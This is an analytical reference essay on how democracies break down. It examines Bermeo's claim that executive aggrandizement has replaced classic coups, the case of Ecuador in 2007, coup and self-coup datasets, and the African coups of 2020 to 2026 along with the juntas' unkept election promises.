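# Executive aggrandizement and the decline of classic coups in democratic breakdown

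## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Democratic backsliding occurs when state actors weaken or remove the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo defined the term this way in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), where she also argued that backsliding has changed since the Cold War. During the Cold War, many democracies fell to soldiers who seized power without setting a date for returning it. Such coups have become rare, and elected presidents and prime ministers now do more of the damage by dismantling the checks on their own power one at a time.

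Some related terms overlap with backsliding but differ in meaning. *Autocratization* is any substantial decline in a country's level of democracy, so it includes an autocracy becoming harsher. *Democratic breakdown* is a country's change from democracy to autocracy, by whatever route. A country can backslide for years without breaking down. *Incumbent takeover* is a sitting leader's expansion of power, fast or slow, in a democracy or an autocracy. "The executive" here means the president or prime minister who heads the government.

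### Six varieties of backsliding

Bermeo distinguishes six varieties of democratic backsliding, which fall into three pairs. In each pair, she finds that the more blatant form is declining while the other is holding steady or growing.

Two of the six are coups, which she defines as illegal attempts by soldiers or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an *open-ended coup*, the classic kind, the plotters set no end to their rule. In a *promissory coup*, they present the ouster as a defence of democracy and publicly promise early elections. Open-ended coups have become rarer, and most successful coups are now promissory. The two kinds differ only in the public promise of early elections, which plotters often break. Elections came five months after the 2009 coup in Honduras, but more than six years after the coups in Gambia (1994), Pakistan (1999) and Fiji (2006). Among the promissory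 coups she reviewed, only Lesotho's led to a substantial improvement in political and civil rights.

The next two terms describe executives who stay in office and expand their own power. In a *self-coup* (also "executive coup" or *autogolpe*), the sitting leader swiftly and illegally seizes extra power, as Alberto Fujimori did when he suspended Peru's constitution in 1992. In *executive aggrandizement*, an elected executive slowly weakens the checks on executive power, one by one, through some sort of vote or by legal decree. Bermeo considers this legal form the defining feature of aggrandizement. She finds that self-coups in democracies have almost disappeared and that aggrandizement has become more common.

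The last two terms concern elections. *Election-day fraud* means stuffing ballot boxes or falsifying the count. *Strategic election manipulation* means tilting the contest long before polling day in ways that do not look like fraud, such as keeping rivals off the ballot, hampering voter registration, packing the electoral commission, or spending public money on the incumbent's campaign. On her reading, open fraud has declined, while manipulation has grown and often accompanies aggrandizement.

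| Variety | Who acts | Pace | Executive replaced? | Legal form | Trend according to Bermeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other state elites | Sudden | Yes | None | Falling |
| Promissory coup | Soldiers or other state elites | Sudden | Yes | None, though judges and legislators often back it | Persisting, with a larger share of successful coups |
| Self-coup | The elected executive | Sudden | No | None; the leader suspends the constitution | Falling |
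| Executive aggrandizement | The elected executive, with allied assemblies or courts | Gradual | No | Votes and decrees | Rising |
| Election-day fraud | Incumbents and their agents | Polling day | No | None | Falling |
| Strategic election manipulation | Incumbents and their agents | Long before polling day | No | Few obvious violations | Rising |

Each pair compares people in roughly the same position. Officers who might once have ruled without limit now promise elections, and presidents who might once have shut the legislature now outvote their opponents there. A looser version of the claim, that elected strongmen have "replaced" coups, links the officers in one pair to the presidents in the other. It needs a separate argument, because officers who decide against a coup do not become the presidents who pack courts. The decline in coups and the rise in aggrandizement could be unrelated,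 or presidents could have more time to expand their power because armies are less likely to remove them.

Aggrandizement is harder to distinguish from ordinary reform, because elected governments often change electoral laws and reorganize courts. Two later works offer tests for when such changes become dangerous. Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, count a case as backsliding only if at least two of the following deteriorate: competition, participation and accountability. Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, requires a roughly simultaneous attack on horizontal accountability (the executive's answerability to courts, legislators and auditors) and vertical accountability (its answerability to voters and the opposition). A government that only weakens the courts may be experimenting with institutions, but Laebens takes the combination as a sign of intent, because a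 government that also tilts elections is making itself hard to remove. Her test also includes failed attempts, which studies of famous collapses miss. Only a minority of her 26 cases ended in breakdown through incumbent takeover.

All these definitions make slowness or legality part of the concept. Waldner and Lust describe a series of incremental actions, "not a one-time coup de grâce". Laebens excludes leaders who suspend democratic institutions altogether, and Bermeo requires a vote or a decree. If a president erodes checks on executive power for eight years and on the last day sends troops to close parliament, the eight years count as aggrandizement and the last day as a self-coup. Counting the two separately cannot show whether one tends to lead to the other.

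### Why the methods changed

Bermeo treats the new mix as a rational response to incentives, many of which foreign governments created. Donors began to cut aid after illegal ousters of elected governments, and she sees strong evidence that these sanctions reduced the number of coups. Plotters who still stage coups promise elections to avoid or soften the sanctions.

Election monitoring works in a similar way on her account. Once observers made open fraud riskier, politicians who wanted to cheat had reason to do it earlier and less visibly. She acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether monitors, changing norms or independent parallel counts reduced open fraud. Judith Kelley, whose book on monitoring Bermeo cites, rejects the idea that observers simply pushed cheating into other forms, though she agrees that much of it now happens before election day.

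Bermeo attributes leaders' use of aggrandizement to the legitimacy that votes and laws give it. A leader who wins a referendum or a legislative vote can present the result as the people's mandate. A foreign government that objects appears to be attacking the country's sovereignty, and it has to prove bad intent behind changes, such as those to broadcasting law, that established democracies make routinely. The institution under attack may also be hard to defend because it shields corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners. Bermeo adds that some leaders have a domestic motive and rebuild institutions to avoid the fate of predecessors whom courts, legislators and street protests had driven out. This account is plausible but more interpretive than her account of coups, for which she can cite research on sanctions. She cites no comparable test of whether leaders choose aggrandizement because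 votes and laws shield them.

The same features weaken resistance at home. Changes to district boundaries or the membership of an electoral commission are too arcane to draw mass protests. Court-packing is easier to explain, but governments can easily dismiss the judges and journalists who object to it as special interests, and civic groups with foreign funding as tools of outsiders. Each measure also gives people a reason to wait for something worse before they act. Slow slides, as Bermeo puts it, often lack the "bright spark that ignites an effective call to action". Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and similarly concluded that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions.

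Bermeo gives another explanation for weak resistance. She writes that aggrandizement takes place where a majority that supports it is already forming, and where performance failures and internal quarrels have weakened the opposition. A sudden and flagrant act would be dangerous for the leader if opponents mainly lack a signal, because it would supply one, but it might do the leader little harm if they mainly lack numbers.

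### Ecuador in 2007

Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador in January 2007, after a decade in which his three elected predecessors had all lost office early. He had no legislators of his own in Congress and had promised a new constitution. He warned that he and his supporters "had won the elections, but not power". Bermeo uses his presidency as one of her main examples of aggrandizement because he changed basic institutions and always had an electoral mandate to do so.

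Correa's first act in office was to call a referendum by decree on whether to elect a constituent assembly to write a new constitution. The opposition majority in Congress resisted, and it removed the president of the Supreme Electoral Tribunal, which ran elections, when the tribunal cleared the way for the vote. In response, the tribunal dismissed the 57 legislators, of 100, who had voted for the removal. Each side could accuse the other of acting illegally. Machado Puertas (2008), in *Ecuador*, calls the removal of the tribunal's president unconstitutional, while the tribunal relied on an election law that allowed it to dismiss any authority who obstructed an electoral process.

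In March, police surrounded the Congress building to keep the dismissed members out, as the Los Angeles Times' *57 legislators kept out of Ecuador's Congress* describes. On 15 April, almost 82 percent of voters approved the assembly. Later that month, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the legislators should return to their seats. Correa sent a police cordon and threatened prison for any who tried. Congress, which his supporters now controlled, dismissed the tribunal's judges, saying their terms had already ended. According to JURIST's *Ecuador congress dismisses constitutional court judges after reinstatement ruling* (2007), this left Correa in control of all three branches of government.

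In September Correa's coalition won 80 of the assembly's 130 seats. The assembly opened on 29 November and issued its first decree, Constituent Mandate No. 1, the same day. The Carter Center's *Report on the Constituent Assembly of the Republic of Ecuador* (2008) gives the contents and the votes:

- The assembly claimed "full powers" and placed its decisions above every other legal rule. It barred all review of them and threatened to remove and try any judge who acted against them (90 votes for this article).
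- It took over the functions of the legislature and declared the members of Congress in recess, without pay or immunity, and forbade them to convene themselves. This article drew 110 votes, the most of any, and 30 more than Correa's coalition had seats.
- It ended the terms of the comptroller, the attorney general and several other officials, and named provisional replacements (87 votes).
- It confirmed the judges of the Supreme Court and the members of the Constitutional Tribunal in their posts, though the decree had just forbidden them to review anything the assembly did (91 votes).

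This process was slow compared with a coup and included two popular votes, but it also closed an elected legislature in a day.

### What counts as a decisive rupture

Whether the closure of Congress was already a rupture depends on how "rupture" is defined. The working definitions below were written for this reference, and none of the works above uses them in this form.

A *decisive rupture* is a single dateable act that ends effective electoral competition or effective checks on the ruler. It may involve a *legal break*, which is an act openly outside the constitution, or a *test of obedience*, which is a moment whose outcome depends on whether soldiers, judges or officials comply. A president who orders troops to bar the doors of parliament produces both. A rupture can also happen without either, as when a court full of the president's appointees disqualifies the only serious challenger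 in a formally valid ruling that nobody thinks of disobeying. Legal breaks and tests of obedience don't always cause a rupture, since leaders sometimes violate a constitution or overcome a mutinous officer and still lose the next election.

The strongest evidence for a rupture in Ecuador is that after 29 November 2007 no elected body outside the president's control could block a law, and no court could lawfully review what the assembly did. Whether there was a legal break is disputed. Four opposition parties argued that the statute voters had approved in April did not permit the assembly to close Congress or remove officials before a second referendum. Machado Puertas also holds that the assembly took legislative functions that did not belong to it. Correa's side could answer that voters had asked for an assembly and that the assembly spoke for them.

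The closure of Congress was a weak test of obedience. LatinNews' *ECUADOR* (2007) records that Congress voted itself a one-month recess on the eve of the assembly's opening, so nobody had to remove members by force. When Congress disbanded in November, its head said that members were taking their normal break and would return in January, and he called an indefinite recess illegal and unconstitutional. Members did convene in January, and the assembly's president said that it would ignore whatever they decided, according to JURIST's *Ecuador lawmakers convene despite legislature suspension* (2008). The real test had probably come in March and April, when the police twice showed whose orders they would follow about who could enter the chamber.

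Electoral competition, by contrast, survived. The assembly was to legislate only until voters had approved a constitution and general elections had followed. Correa's party later suffered defeats in local elections, and in 2015, amid mass protests, he announced that he would not run in 2017. The closure of Congress was therefore plausibly a rupture in checks, perhaps a temporary one, but probably not the end of democracy. It came in the president's first year, before the restrictions on the media and the changes to districts and party licensing that make up much of Bermeo's account. World Politics Review's *Populist Playbook* calls Correa's rule a "slow death" of democracy, which is compatible with an abrupt rupture near the start.

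A rupture also differs from a *threshold year*, the year in which an index reclassifies a country as an autocracy. The Liberal Democracy Index of V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, uses country experts' judgments about elections, rights and checks on power to rate countries from 0 to 1. To separate democracies from autocracies, researchers have to choose a cutoff score or a set of criteria. A country can cross that line after a run of small losses, in a year when nothing memorable happened. It can also suffer a dramatic rupture without crossing the line, because it started far above it or was already below it.

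Crossing the threshold into autocracy does not identify what changed in a country. Waldner and Lust report that in Polity IV, an older dataset, 84 combinations of component scores can produce the one-point drop that moves a country into the autocratic category. Datasets also agree much less about change than about level. Measures of regime type correlate at about 0.85, but the average correlation among five indicators of backsliding is only 0.33. Researchers who work with cut-offs know they are adjustable, and Williamson, Akor and Edgell shift the thresholds that delimit an episode of decline in an appendix section of *Democracy in Trouble*. The year a country crosses a threshold can help a researcher look for a rupture, but dating the rupture requires a history of what the leader did and who obeyed.

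Testing the claim therefore means answering three questions. Did the mix of methods change, after adjusting for the number of democracies and elections in which coups, self-coups and frauds could have happened? When leaders erode democracy gradually, does the process usually end in a decisive rupture, or do most of them stop short, lose office, or reach autocracy without any single act that ends competition or checks? When a rupture does occur, did the earlier erosion make it easier, for instance by removing the judges and officers who would have refused to comply, or did it merely happen first?

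## Counts of coups against elected governments

Bermeo's coup trend uses data from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). Powell and Thyne define a coup as Bermeo does, but also require the attempt to be open. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters take power and hold it for at least seven days.

This definition is narrower than everyday usage. The attempt must threaten the chief executive, so the list omits the Argentine officers who forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959 but left him in office. It must also be illegal, so the list omits a Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008. Bolivia in 2019 is hard to classify under this rule because the army chief suggested that the president resign. The plotters must come from inside the state, which excludes rebels, crowds and invading armies but includes civilians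 such as Mamadou Dia, the Senegalese prime minister whose attempt in 1962 failed for lack of military support. A president who seizes extra power doesn't count either, and researchers who study self-coups keep separate lists.

Under the seven-day rule, the Soviet coup of 1991 counts as a failure because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne call this cutoff somewhat arbitrary. The alternative is to ask whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but that requires knowing their motives, and coup leaders almost always say they want democracy.

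They also leave out plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. They started from fourteen earlier datasets and checked 1,259 alleged coups against news archives and other records. They rejected about 810, most often because they found no evidence of the event, nobody had openly moved to take power, or the event was really insurgent fighting. The final list has 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

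The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center covers a wider range of events. It lists 1,161 between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Its categories include "auto-coups", the center's term for self-coups. Two updates, in January 2025 and February 2026, added 161 events. Cline Center staff found 113 of these by reviewing a third dataset, Colpus, and cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded, so most of the increase reflects archival work rather than a surge in coups.

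The Colpus dataset distinguishes *leader reshuffling coups*, which preserve the existing ruling coalition, from *regime change coups*, which significantly alter it. In *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) find that poverty, an established predictor of coups, predicts only regime change coups. Pooling the two kinds can therefore hide a difference in their causes.

### Why the denominator matters

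"Coups have become rarer" can refer to the number of all coups, the number of coups against democracies, or the chance that any one democracy suffers a coup. These measures can move in different directions, as the following invented figures show.

| | Period A | Period B | Period C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Democracies | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| Coup attempts in all countries | 20 | 12 | 16 |
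| Coup attempts against democracies | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Attempts as a share of democracies | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |

From A to B, the total number of attempts falls by 40 percent, the number against democracies rises by a quarter, and the risk to an average democracy halves. From B to C, the total rises by a third while the risk to an average democracy falls by a third. Period C could therefore be accurately described as having a wave of coups, even though the risk to an average democracy is the lowest of the three periods.

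The last row is the best guide to whether soldiers threaten elected governments less than they used to, but it can also mislead. If the 40 democracies of period A still suffer four attempts in period B, and the 60 new ones suffer only one between them, the average risk halves although nothing has changed in the original 40. A similar effect probably accounts for part of the observed decline, because many of the democracies that appeared after 1989 are in Europe, where Powell and Thyne found only 12 of their 457 attempts.

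### The decline from 1950 to 2014

Bermeo measures coups as a percentage of democracies, using Polity IV to decide which countries were democratic each year. The chance that a democracy would face a coup attempt fell to a thirty-year low after 1995. It rose slightly towards 2010 but stayed well below its level in the 1960s. The chance of a successful coup dropped almost to zero in the early 2000s and then rose a little.

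The total for all countries fell as well, so her result doesn't depend on the growing number of democracies. Worldwide attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, when twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and another twelve in 1966. Smaller peaks followed in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Powell and Thyne warn that they may have missed attempts in the earliest years and in countries that Western reporters seldom covered. Missing early attempts would make the true decline steeper than the recorded one. But attempts have become more likely to succeed. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 succeeded, compared with an average of about half over the whole period.

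Bermeo also finds that promissory coups rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. The total number of coups was falling, so the larger share doesn't mean that promissory coups became more frequent. She counts twelve successful promissory coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012. If the 85 percent refers to the same group, there were only about fourteen successful coups in total, and reclassifying one would move the share by about seven percentage points. A few such changes wouldn't erase the increase from 35 percent.

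### What followed the promissory coups

The first of the twelve coups, in Haiti in 1991, never led to the promised elections. President Jean-Bertrand Aristide returned in 1994 after a foreign intervention reversed the coup. Elections followed the other eleven, though few came quickly. They took more than six years in Gambia, not counting the sham elections that the coup leader, Yahya Jammeh, organised in 1996 and 1997, and more than four years in Madagascar after its 2009 coup.

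The plotters or their preferred candidates won half of the elections that Western observers rated acceptable. Jammeh won in 2001 with 53 percent. Frank Bainimarama, who led Fiji's 2006 coup and then ruled by decree for over seven years, won in 2014 with 59 percent. After Fiji's 2000 coup, the civilian whom the army had chosen as interim prime minister won. In Madagascar, the coup leader Andry Rajoelina and the president he had ousted were both barred from running, and Rajoelina's stand-in beat the ex-president's. Bermeo also counts Mali's 2013 election and, more tentatively, Honduras's 2009 election, where the ousted president organised a boycott.

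Observers accepted most of the elections and some of the coups had many supporters, so these victories don't show that the plotters cheated. But the winners had often chosen the date and the list of candidates, and had governed between the coup and the vote. None of these countries had regained its earlier level of freedom when she wrote, although she considered it too soon to judge Fiji's new government.

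Opponents of the coup won in Lesotho, the one case of substantial improvement, and in Niger, Pakistan, Thailand and Guinea-Bissau. After Thailand's 2006 coup, the generals held the promised election in December 2007 and let allies of the ousted prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, govern. In May 2014 the army took power again, this time without promising elections. A researcher who stopped in 2008 would miss the second coup and find the first fairly benign.

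In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans find that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting regimes, while most later ones were followed by competitive elections. They attribute the change to international pressure. Western governments had strategic reasons to tolerate friendly juntas during the Cold War, and were freer afterwards to make aid conditional on a return to elections. Consistent with this, the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold competitive elections after a coup.

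Comparing countries that depend more and less on aid gives better evidence than the before-and-after trend, because so much else changed around 1991. It isn't conclusive, since aid-dependent countries also differ from others in wealth and in the strength of their armies. Bermeo cites the same article for her view that sanctions reduced the number of coups. Her bleaker account of the aftermath is compatible with Marinov and Goemans's because her twelve coups all removed elected governments, while they study coups of all kinds, including coups against dictators, after which almost any competitive election is an improvement.

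### The coups of 2020 to 2026

Soldiers began taking power more often in 2020. The Institute for Security Studies' *Tackling democratic subversions is the pathway to preventing coups in Africa* lists eleven successful coups in nine African countries: Mali (2020 and 2021), Guinea, Chad and Sudan (all 2021), Burkina Faso (twice in 2022), Niger and Gabon (both 2023), and Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau (both 2025). Myanmar's coup in February 2021 brings the total to twelve.

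Other counts differ slightly. AFP's *Africa coups* (2025) lists ten successful coups in Africa over five years. Chad is the most doubtful of the eleven, because Mahamat Déby took over after his father, the president, had died. The army bypassed the constitutional successor but did not unseat a sitting president.

The twelve successful coups between the start of 2020 and late 2026 work out to about 1.7 a year. The average in Powell and Thyne's data was 3.7 a year from 1950 to 2010, and 1.5 a year from 2003 to 2010. The rate was probably lower from 2011 to 2019. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* uses an updated version of the same data and gives a total of 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024, 18 more than the total through 2010. Ten of the twelve recent coups had happened by the end of 2024, which leaves about eight for 2011 to 2019. These rough sums combine different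 versions and lists, but they suggest that the recent wave brought coups back to about the pace of the 2000s, well below that of the 1960s.

Far fewer of the twelve removed democratic governments. Six clearly did not:

- The second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso removed transitional authorities that had themselves come out of a coup.
- Sudan's army dissolved an unelected government in which it shared power with civilians.
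- In Chad and Gabon, one family had ruled for decades.
- Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, had replaced the constitution and then won a disputed third term.

Burkina Faso before its January 2022 coup and Niger before its 2023 coup can most plausibly be called democracies. Burkina Faso's president had won re-election in 2020, and Niger's, Mohamed Bazoum, had taken office in 2021 in the country's first transfer of power between elected presidents.

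The remaining four are borderline. Mali's president had won re-election in 2018 but faced mass protests after disputed legislative elections in 2020. Myanmar's army removed a party that had just won a landslide, but the constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers. Rajoelina, by then president of Madagascar, had won his last election in 2023, but most opposition candidates boycotted it.

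In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers staged a coup three days after the vote, before officials had announced a result. Both leading candidates were claiming victory. According to Castanet's *Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau appear on state television saying they have seized power*, the authorities had barred the incumbent's main challenger and his party from the race. The opposition argued that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló's term had expired in February, though the Supreme Court had extended it to September.

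The number of democracies among the targets is therefore between two and six. This grouping is informal, and several cases could be classified differently under an index with fixed criteria. Even six would mean less than one successful coup against a democracy a year. With roughly ninety democracies, the annual risk to each was between 0.3 and 1 percent. The twelve promissory coups from 1990 to 2012 come to about one every two years, which is within the same range. The recent wave is therefore not clear evidence that democracies have become more exposed to successful coups than in the two decades after the Cold War, though it does show that the decline stopped some time ago.

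In Benin on 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon and named a lieutenant colonel to lead the country. Talon was due to leave office the following April at the end of his second term, according to TRT World's *Soldiers in Benin announce power grab, removing President Talon*. Loyal troops kept control, so the event counts as a failed attempt under the seven-day rule. It came within about eight weeks of the coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) describes this concentration as new even for Africa's recent history.

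The attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 is harder to classify. Soldiers attacked the airport in the capital, Niamey, and fought overnight against forces loyal to the junta. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) calls it a mutiny and reports that Russian troops helped put it down. The Conversation's *Niger's failed coup is a warning to the Sahel's military rulers* (2026) describes an apparent attempt to seize power, and the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026) names both possibilities in its title. The classification depends on whether the soldiers meant to remove the junta's leader or only to press grievances.

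Powell and Thyne entered the event in Niger as a tentative coup attempt on the day it happened and promised to code the outcome within a week. They also announced updates that would substantially revise their data, so any total drawn from it in 2026 is provisional. Their decision on Niger will not change the count for democracies, because the government under attack was a junta.

### Which juntas kept their promises

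Almost all the recent coup leaders promised elections or a return to civilian rule. The Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval* compares these promises with what happened in seven African countries. The table adds Myanmar, Sudan and the latest events in Guinea-Bissau.

| Country | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | Elections, with repeated postponements | In July 2025 the transitional parliament gave Assimi Goïta a five-year term, renewable without a vote |
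| Myanmar | Elections after a one-year state of emergency | The army extended the emergency repeatedly; voting began in December 2025 without the party it had ousted |
| Chad | A transition to democracy | Déby ran for president in 2024 and won |
| Guinea | A two-year transition, with elections in 2024 | Mamady Doumbouya delayed the vote to December 2025, ran and won |
| Sudan | Elections in July 2023 | Civil war began in April 2023, and no election took place |
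| Burkina Faso | Civilian rule by July 2024 | In May 2024 Ibrahim Traoré extended military rule by five years |
| Niger | A return to democracy within three years | In March 2025 Abdourahamane Tiani became president for a five-year transition |
| Gabon | A swift return to civilian rule | Brice Oligui Nguema ran in April 2025 and won with 94.9 percent |
| Madagascar | Civilian rule within 18 to 24 months | The timetable sets a presidential election for 2027 |
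| Guinea-Bissau | A one-year transition | In November 2026 the junta moved the election from December 2026 to November 2028 |

Gabon came closest to keeping its promise, holding an election twenty months after the coup. The general who led the coup ran and won, although an African Union rule bars coup leaders from standing. The leaders of Chad and Guinea broke the same rule. Madagascar's deadline has not yet passed.

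Guinea-Bissau's junta has postponed elections until 2028. The Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that General Horta Inta-a decreed the delay on the first anniversary of the coup, saying the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote were missing. The junta's transition charter bars him from running. However, The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Delays Elections by Two Years* (2026) reports that voters approved a constitutional change in August 2026 that gives the president more power. Juntas can evidently use referendums to strengthen the executive, much as elected presidents do.

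No recent junta has yet handed power to an opponent who won an election, whereas opponents won after five of the twelve earlier promissory coups. The comparison is imperfect because most of the recent coups were against autocracies and several transitions are unfinished. Classifying coups by their leaders' promises can also mislead. In Burkina Faso, Traoré promised civilian rule within two years, but less than two years later he extended his rule by five years. His opening announcement would make the coup promissory in spirit, yet the country is now under something close to open-ended military rule. Part of the shift from 35 to 85 percent may likewise have been a change only in what coup leaders say.

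In Madagascar in October 2025, an elite army unit switched sides after weeks of protest, and President Andry Rajoelina fled. Under the constitution, the president of the Senate should have taken over. The Senate had removed its president, and the High Constitutional Court cited this vacancy when it invited the coup's leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, to take office. The African Union suspended the country anyway. The Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc, did not, although it had suspended Madagascar in 2009 after a takeover backed by the same army unit. The Institute for Security Studies links the difference to the court's role. This fits Bermeo's argument that plotters adopt democratic and legal language to avoid penalties, and suggests that doing so sometimes works.

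### What the counts cannot explain

Lists of coups leave out those that officers considered and abandoned, which makes it hard to tell why the number fell. Officers may have feared losing foreign aid, their countries may have grown richer, or presidents may have become better at promoting loyal commanders and dividing the army into rival units. Any of these would reduce the count. To separate them, researchers need to compare groups of countries or types of coup. Marinov and Goemans, for example, compare countries that depend on aid with countries that don't. Colpus distinguishes regime change coups from leader reshuffles, which allows another comparison. If rising incomes caused the decline, regime change coups should have fallen more than reshuffles.

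If the sanctions account is right, juntas in the 2020s that can find support outside the West should fear Western penalties less and be slower to hold elections. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have all turned to Russia and put off elections for years. But they are also fighting jihadist insurgencies, which gives their rulers another reason, or excuse, for delay. The three countries are neighbours and have too much in common to show whether the account is correct.

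The counts also do not show whether the decline in coups encouraged executive aggrandizement. Testing that would require evidence of how secure individual presidents felt.

Executive aggrandizement could also make coups more likely, so that a country suffers both in turn. The Institute for Security Studies argues that coups in Africa will continue unless regional bodies respond earlier to democratic crises in their member states. In Guinea, soldiers removed a president who had rewritten the constitution to stay in office, and in Guinea-Bissau they interrupted an election from which the main challenger had been excluded, though these cases may not reflect a general pattern.

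But abuses by the incumbent are at most part of the explanation. allAfrica's *Coups in Africa* lists rifts inside the armed forces and instigation by foreign powers among the causes scholars have proposed. The United Nations Development Programme's paper on the events of 2025 in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin separates long-standing structural causes, recent political developments and immediate triggers, as its earlier work on African coups did (UNDP 2026). In a country where the army had intervened for decades, an excluded candidate or a third term might count as a recent development or a trigger. Guinea-Bissau had already had four coups since independence.

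## Counts of self-coups and election fraud

Bermeo counts five self-coups in democracies during the 1990s: Peru (1992), Armenia and Belarus (both 1995), Zambia (1996) and Haiti (1999). She finds only one from 2000 to 2013, in Niger.

Six self-coups is a very small sample, but the decline is probably more than luck if they were classified correctly. If self-coups had been equally likely in every year from 1990 to 2013, the chance of at most one of the six occurring in the last fourteen years would be about 5 percent. The number of democracies also grew over the period, so the risk to each one fell by more than the number of self-coups did.

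The classification is the weaker part. Bermeo defines a self-coup as an outright suspension of the constitution, and Fujimori's move in Peru clearly qualifies. She also counts Zambia, where President Frederick Chiluba's party amended the constitution through parliament, which kept his main rival, Kenneth Kaunda, off the ballot. By her terms, that looks more like aggrandizement or strategic manipulation. She treats Ecuador in 2007 as aggrandizement, although a constituent assembly closed the elected Congress there in a day. Removing Zambia from the list and adding Ecuador gives four self-coups in the 1990s and two afterwards. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in five.

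Her list also omits failed attempts. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2019), a later edition of her source, counts an auto-coup only if the leader subverts the constitutional order and then imposes an autocratic regime. The heading Bermeo cites from the earlier edition ties these events to "adverse regime change", a label the codebook uses for a drop of at least six points on the 21-point Polity scale or a near-total collapse of central authority. The list leaves out presidents such as Jorge Serrano of Guatemala, who tried to close the legislature in 1993 and was out of office a week later. Bermeo's figures can therefore support a claim that fewer elected leaders made themselves autocrats through auto-coups, but not that fewer tried.

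### Larger lists of self-coups

Researchers disagreed even on where and when self-coups had happened, so Goldsmith (2024) compiled a fuller list in *Power Grabs from the Top*. He merged eight existing datasets with cases he had found himself, and included a case only if the move was sudden and illegal and the leader took part in it directly. He counted 147 self-coups in democracies and autocracies between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year. For each one, he recorded the perpetrators, targets, methods and "flashpoint" date.

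Another 90 candidates fell short of the criteria. Relaxing the criteria enough to include all 90 would raise the total by more than 60 percent, and any trend might then depend on which decades these borderline cases came from.

The newest count for democracies shows the opposite trend from Bermeo's. John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the political scientists behind the Colpus coup data, published it in Asia Times in December 2024, days after President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief declaration of martial law in South Korea. They counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. A third of these occurred in the previous ten years, more than in any other ten-year period.

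A third of 46 is about 15 attempts in a decade, compared with an average of four or five per decade over the previous seventy years. Part of the increase reflects the larger number of democracies. If there were roughly 50 democracies on average between 1945 and 2014 and 90 since, the annual risk of an attempt would have risen from about 0.9 percent per democracy to about 1.7 percent. That is nearly a doubling, compared with a threefold rise in the raw numbers.

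Better coverage could explain some of the rest. Researchers compiled the data when journalists and academics were watching for power grabs by elected leaders, and a failed attempt in 2020 is far better documented than one in 1955. Coverage is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the past decade and the 2000s, when international news was already easy to search.

Bermeo's count and the Colpus count also cover different years. Hers stops in 2013, at about the time the surge that Chin and Wright report begins, so there may well have been a real lull in the 2000s followed by a real increase. The claim that self-coups in democracies have almost disappeared was a reasonable reading of the evidence when Bermeo wrote in 2015, but it is a poor description of the decade that followed.

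The definitions also differ. Bermeo's centres on suspending or annulling the constitution, which only about one in five of the leaders on the Colpus list did. Applied strictly, her definition would cut the 46 cases to about nine. More than half of the attempts targeted the legislature or the courts, and about 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common than emergency declarations like Yoon's, which occurred in only a quarter of the attempts.

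The doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 83 "autocoups" from 1945 to 2023, defined as cases in which leaders extend their constitutional terms by extra-constitutional means. Chin and Wright report that relatively few self-coup attempts in democracies involve evading term limits, so for democracies the two lists may overlap less than readers would expect from their similar names.

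| List | What counts | Regimes | Years | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermeo | An elected leader suspends the constitution outright | Democracies | 1990–2013 | 6 |
| Chin and Wright | A leader acts illegally against others in the regime to stay longer or gain power | Democracies | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Goldsmith | A sudden, illegal power grab in which the leader takes a direct part | All | 1950–2022 | 147 |
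| *Leadership Transitions and Survival* | A leader extends a constitutional term by extra-constitutional means | All | 1945–2023 | 83 |

Self-coups usually succeed, according to the lists that include failures. Chin and Wright put the success rate for elected leaders above four in five, compared with about half for ordinary coups, and in the thesis 64 of 83 self-coups succeeded, or 77 percent. Presidents have an advantage over rebellious officers because they already hold office and can issue orders that look routine. They can also wait for a good moment, and because abandoned plans go unrecorded, the high rate partly reflects which attempts leaders choose to make.

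The damage also seems to last. The thesis compares each country with itself over time and finds that scores on the Polity index fall after an autocoup and remain lower two years later. After ordinary coups, they fall sharply but usually return to their earlier level within two years. This seems to conflict with Bermeo's finding that countries seldom regained their former freedom after promissory coups, but her cases were all democracies. Many ordinary coups replace one autocrat with another, and a country that starts with a low score has little to recover.

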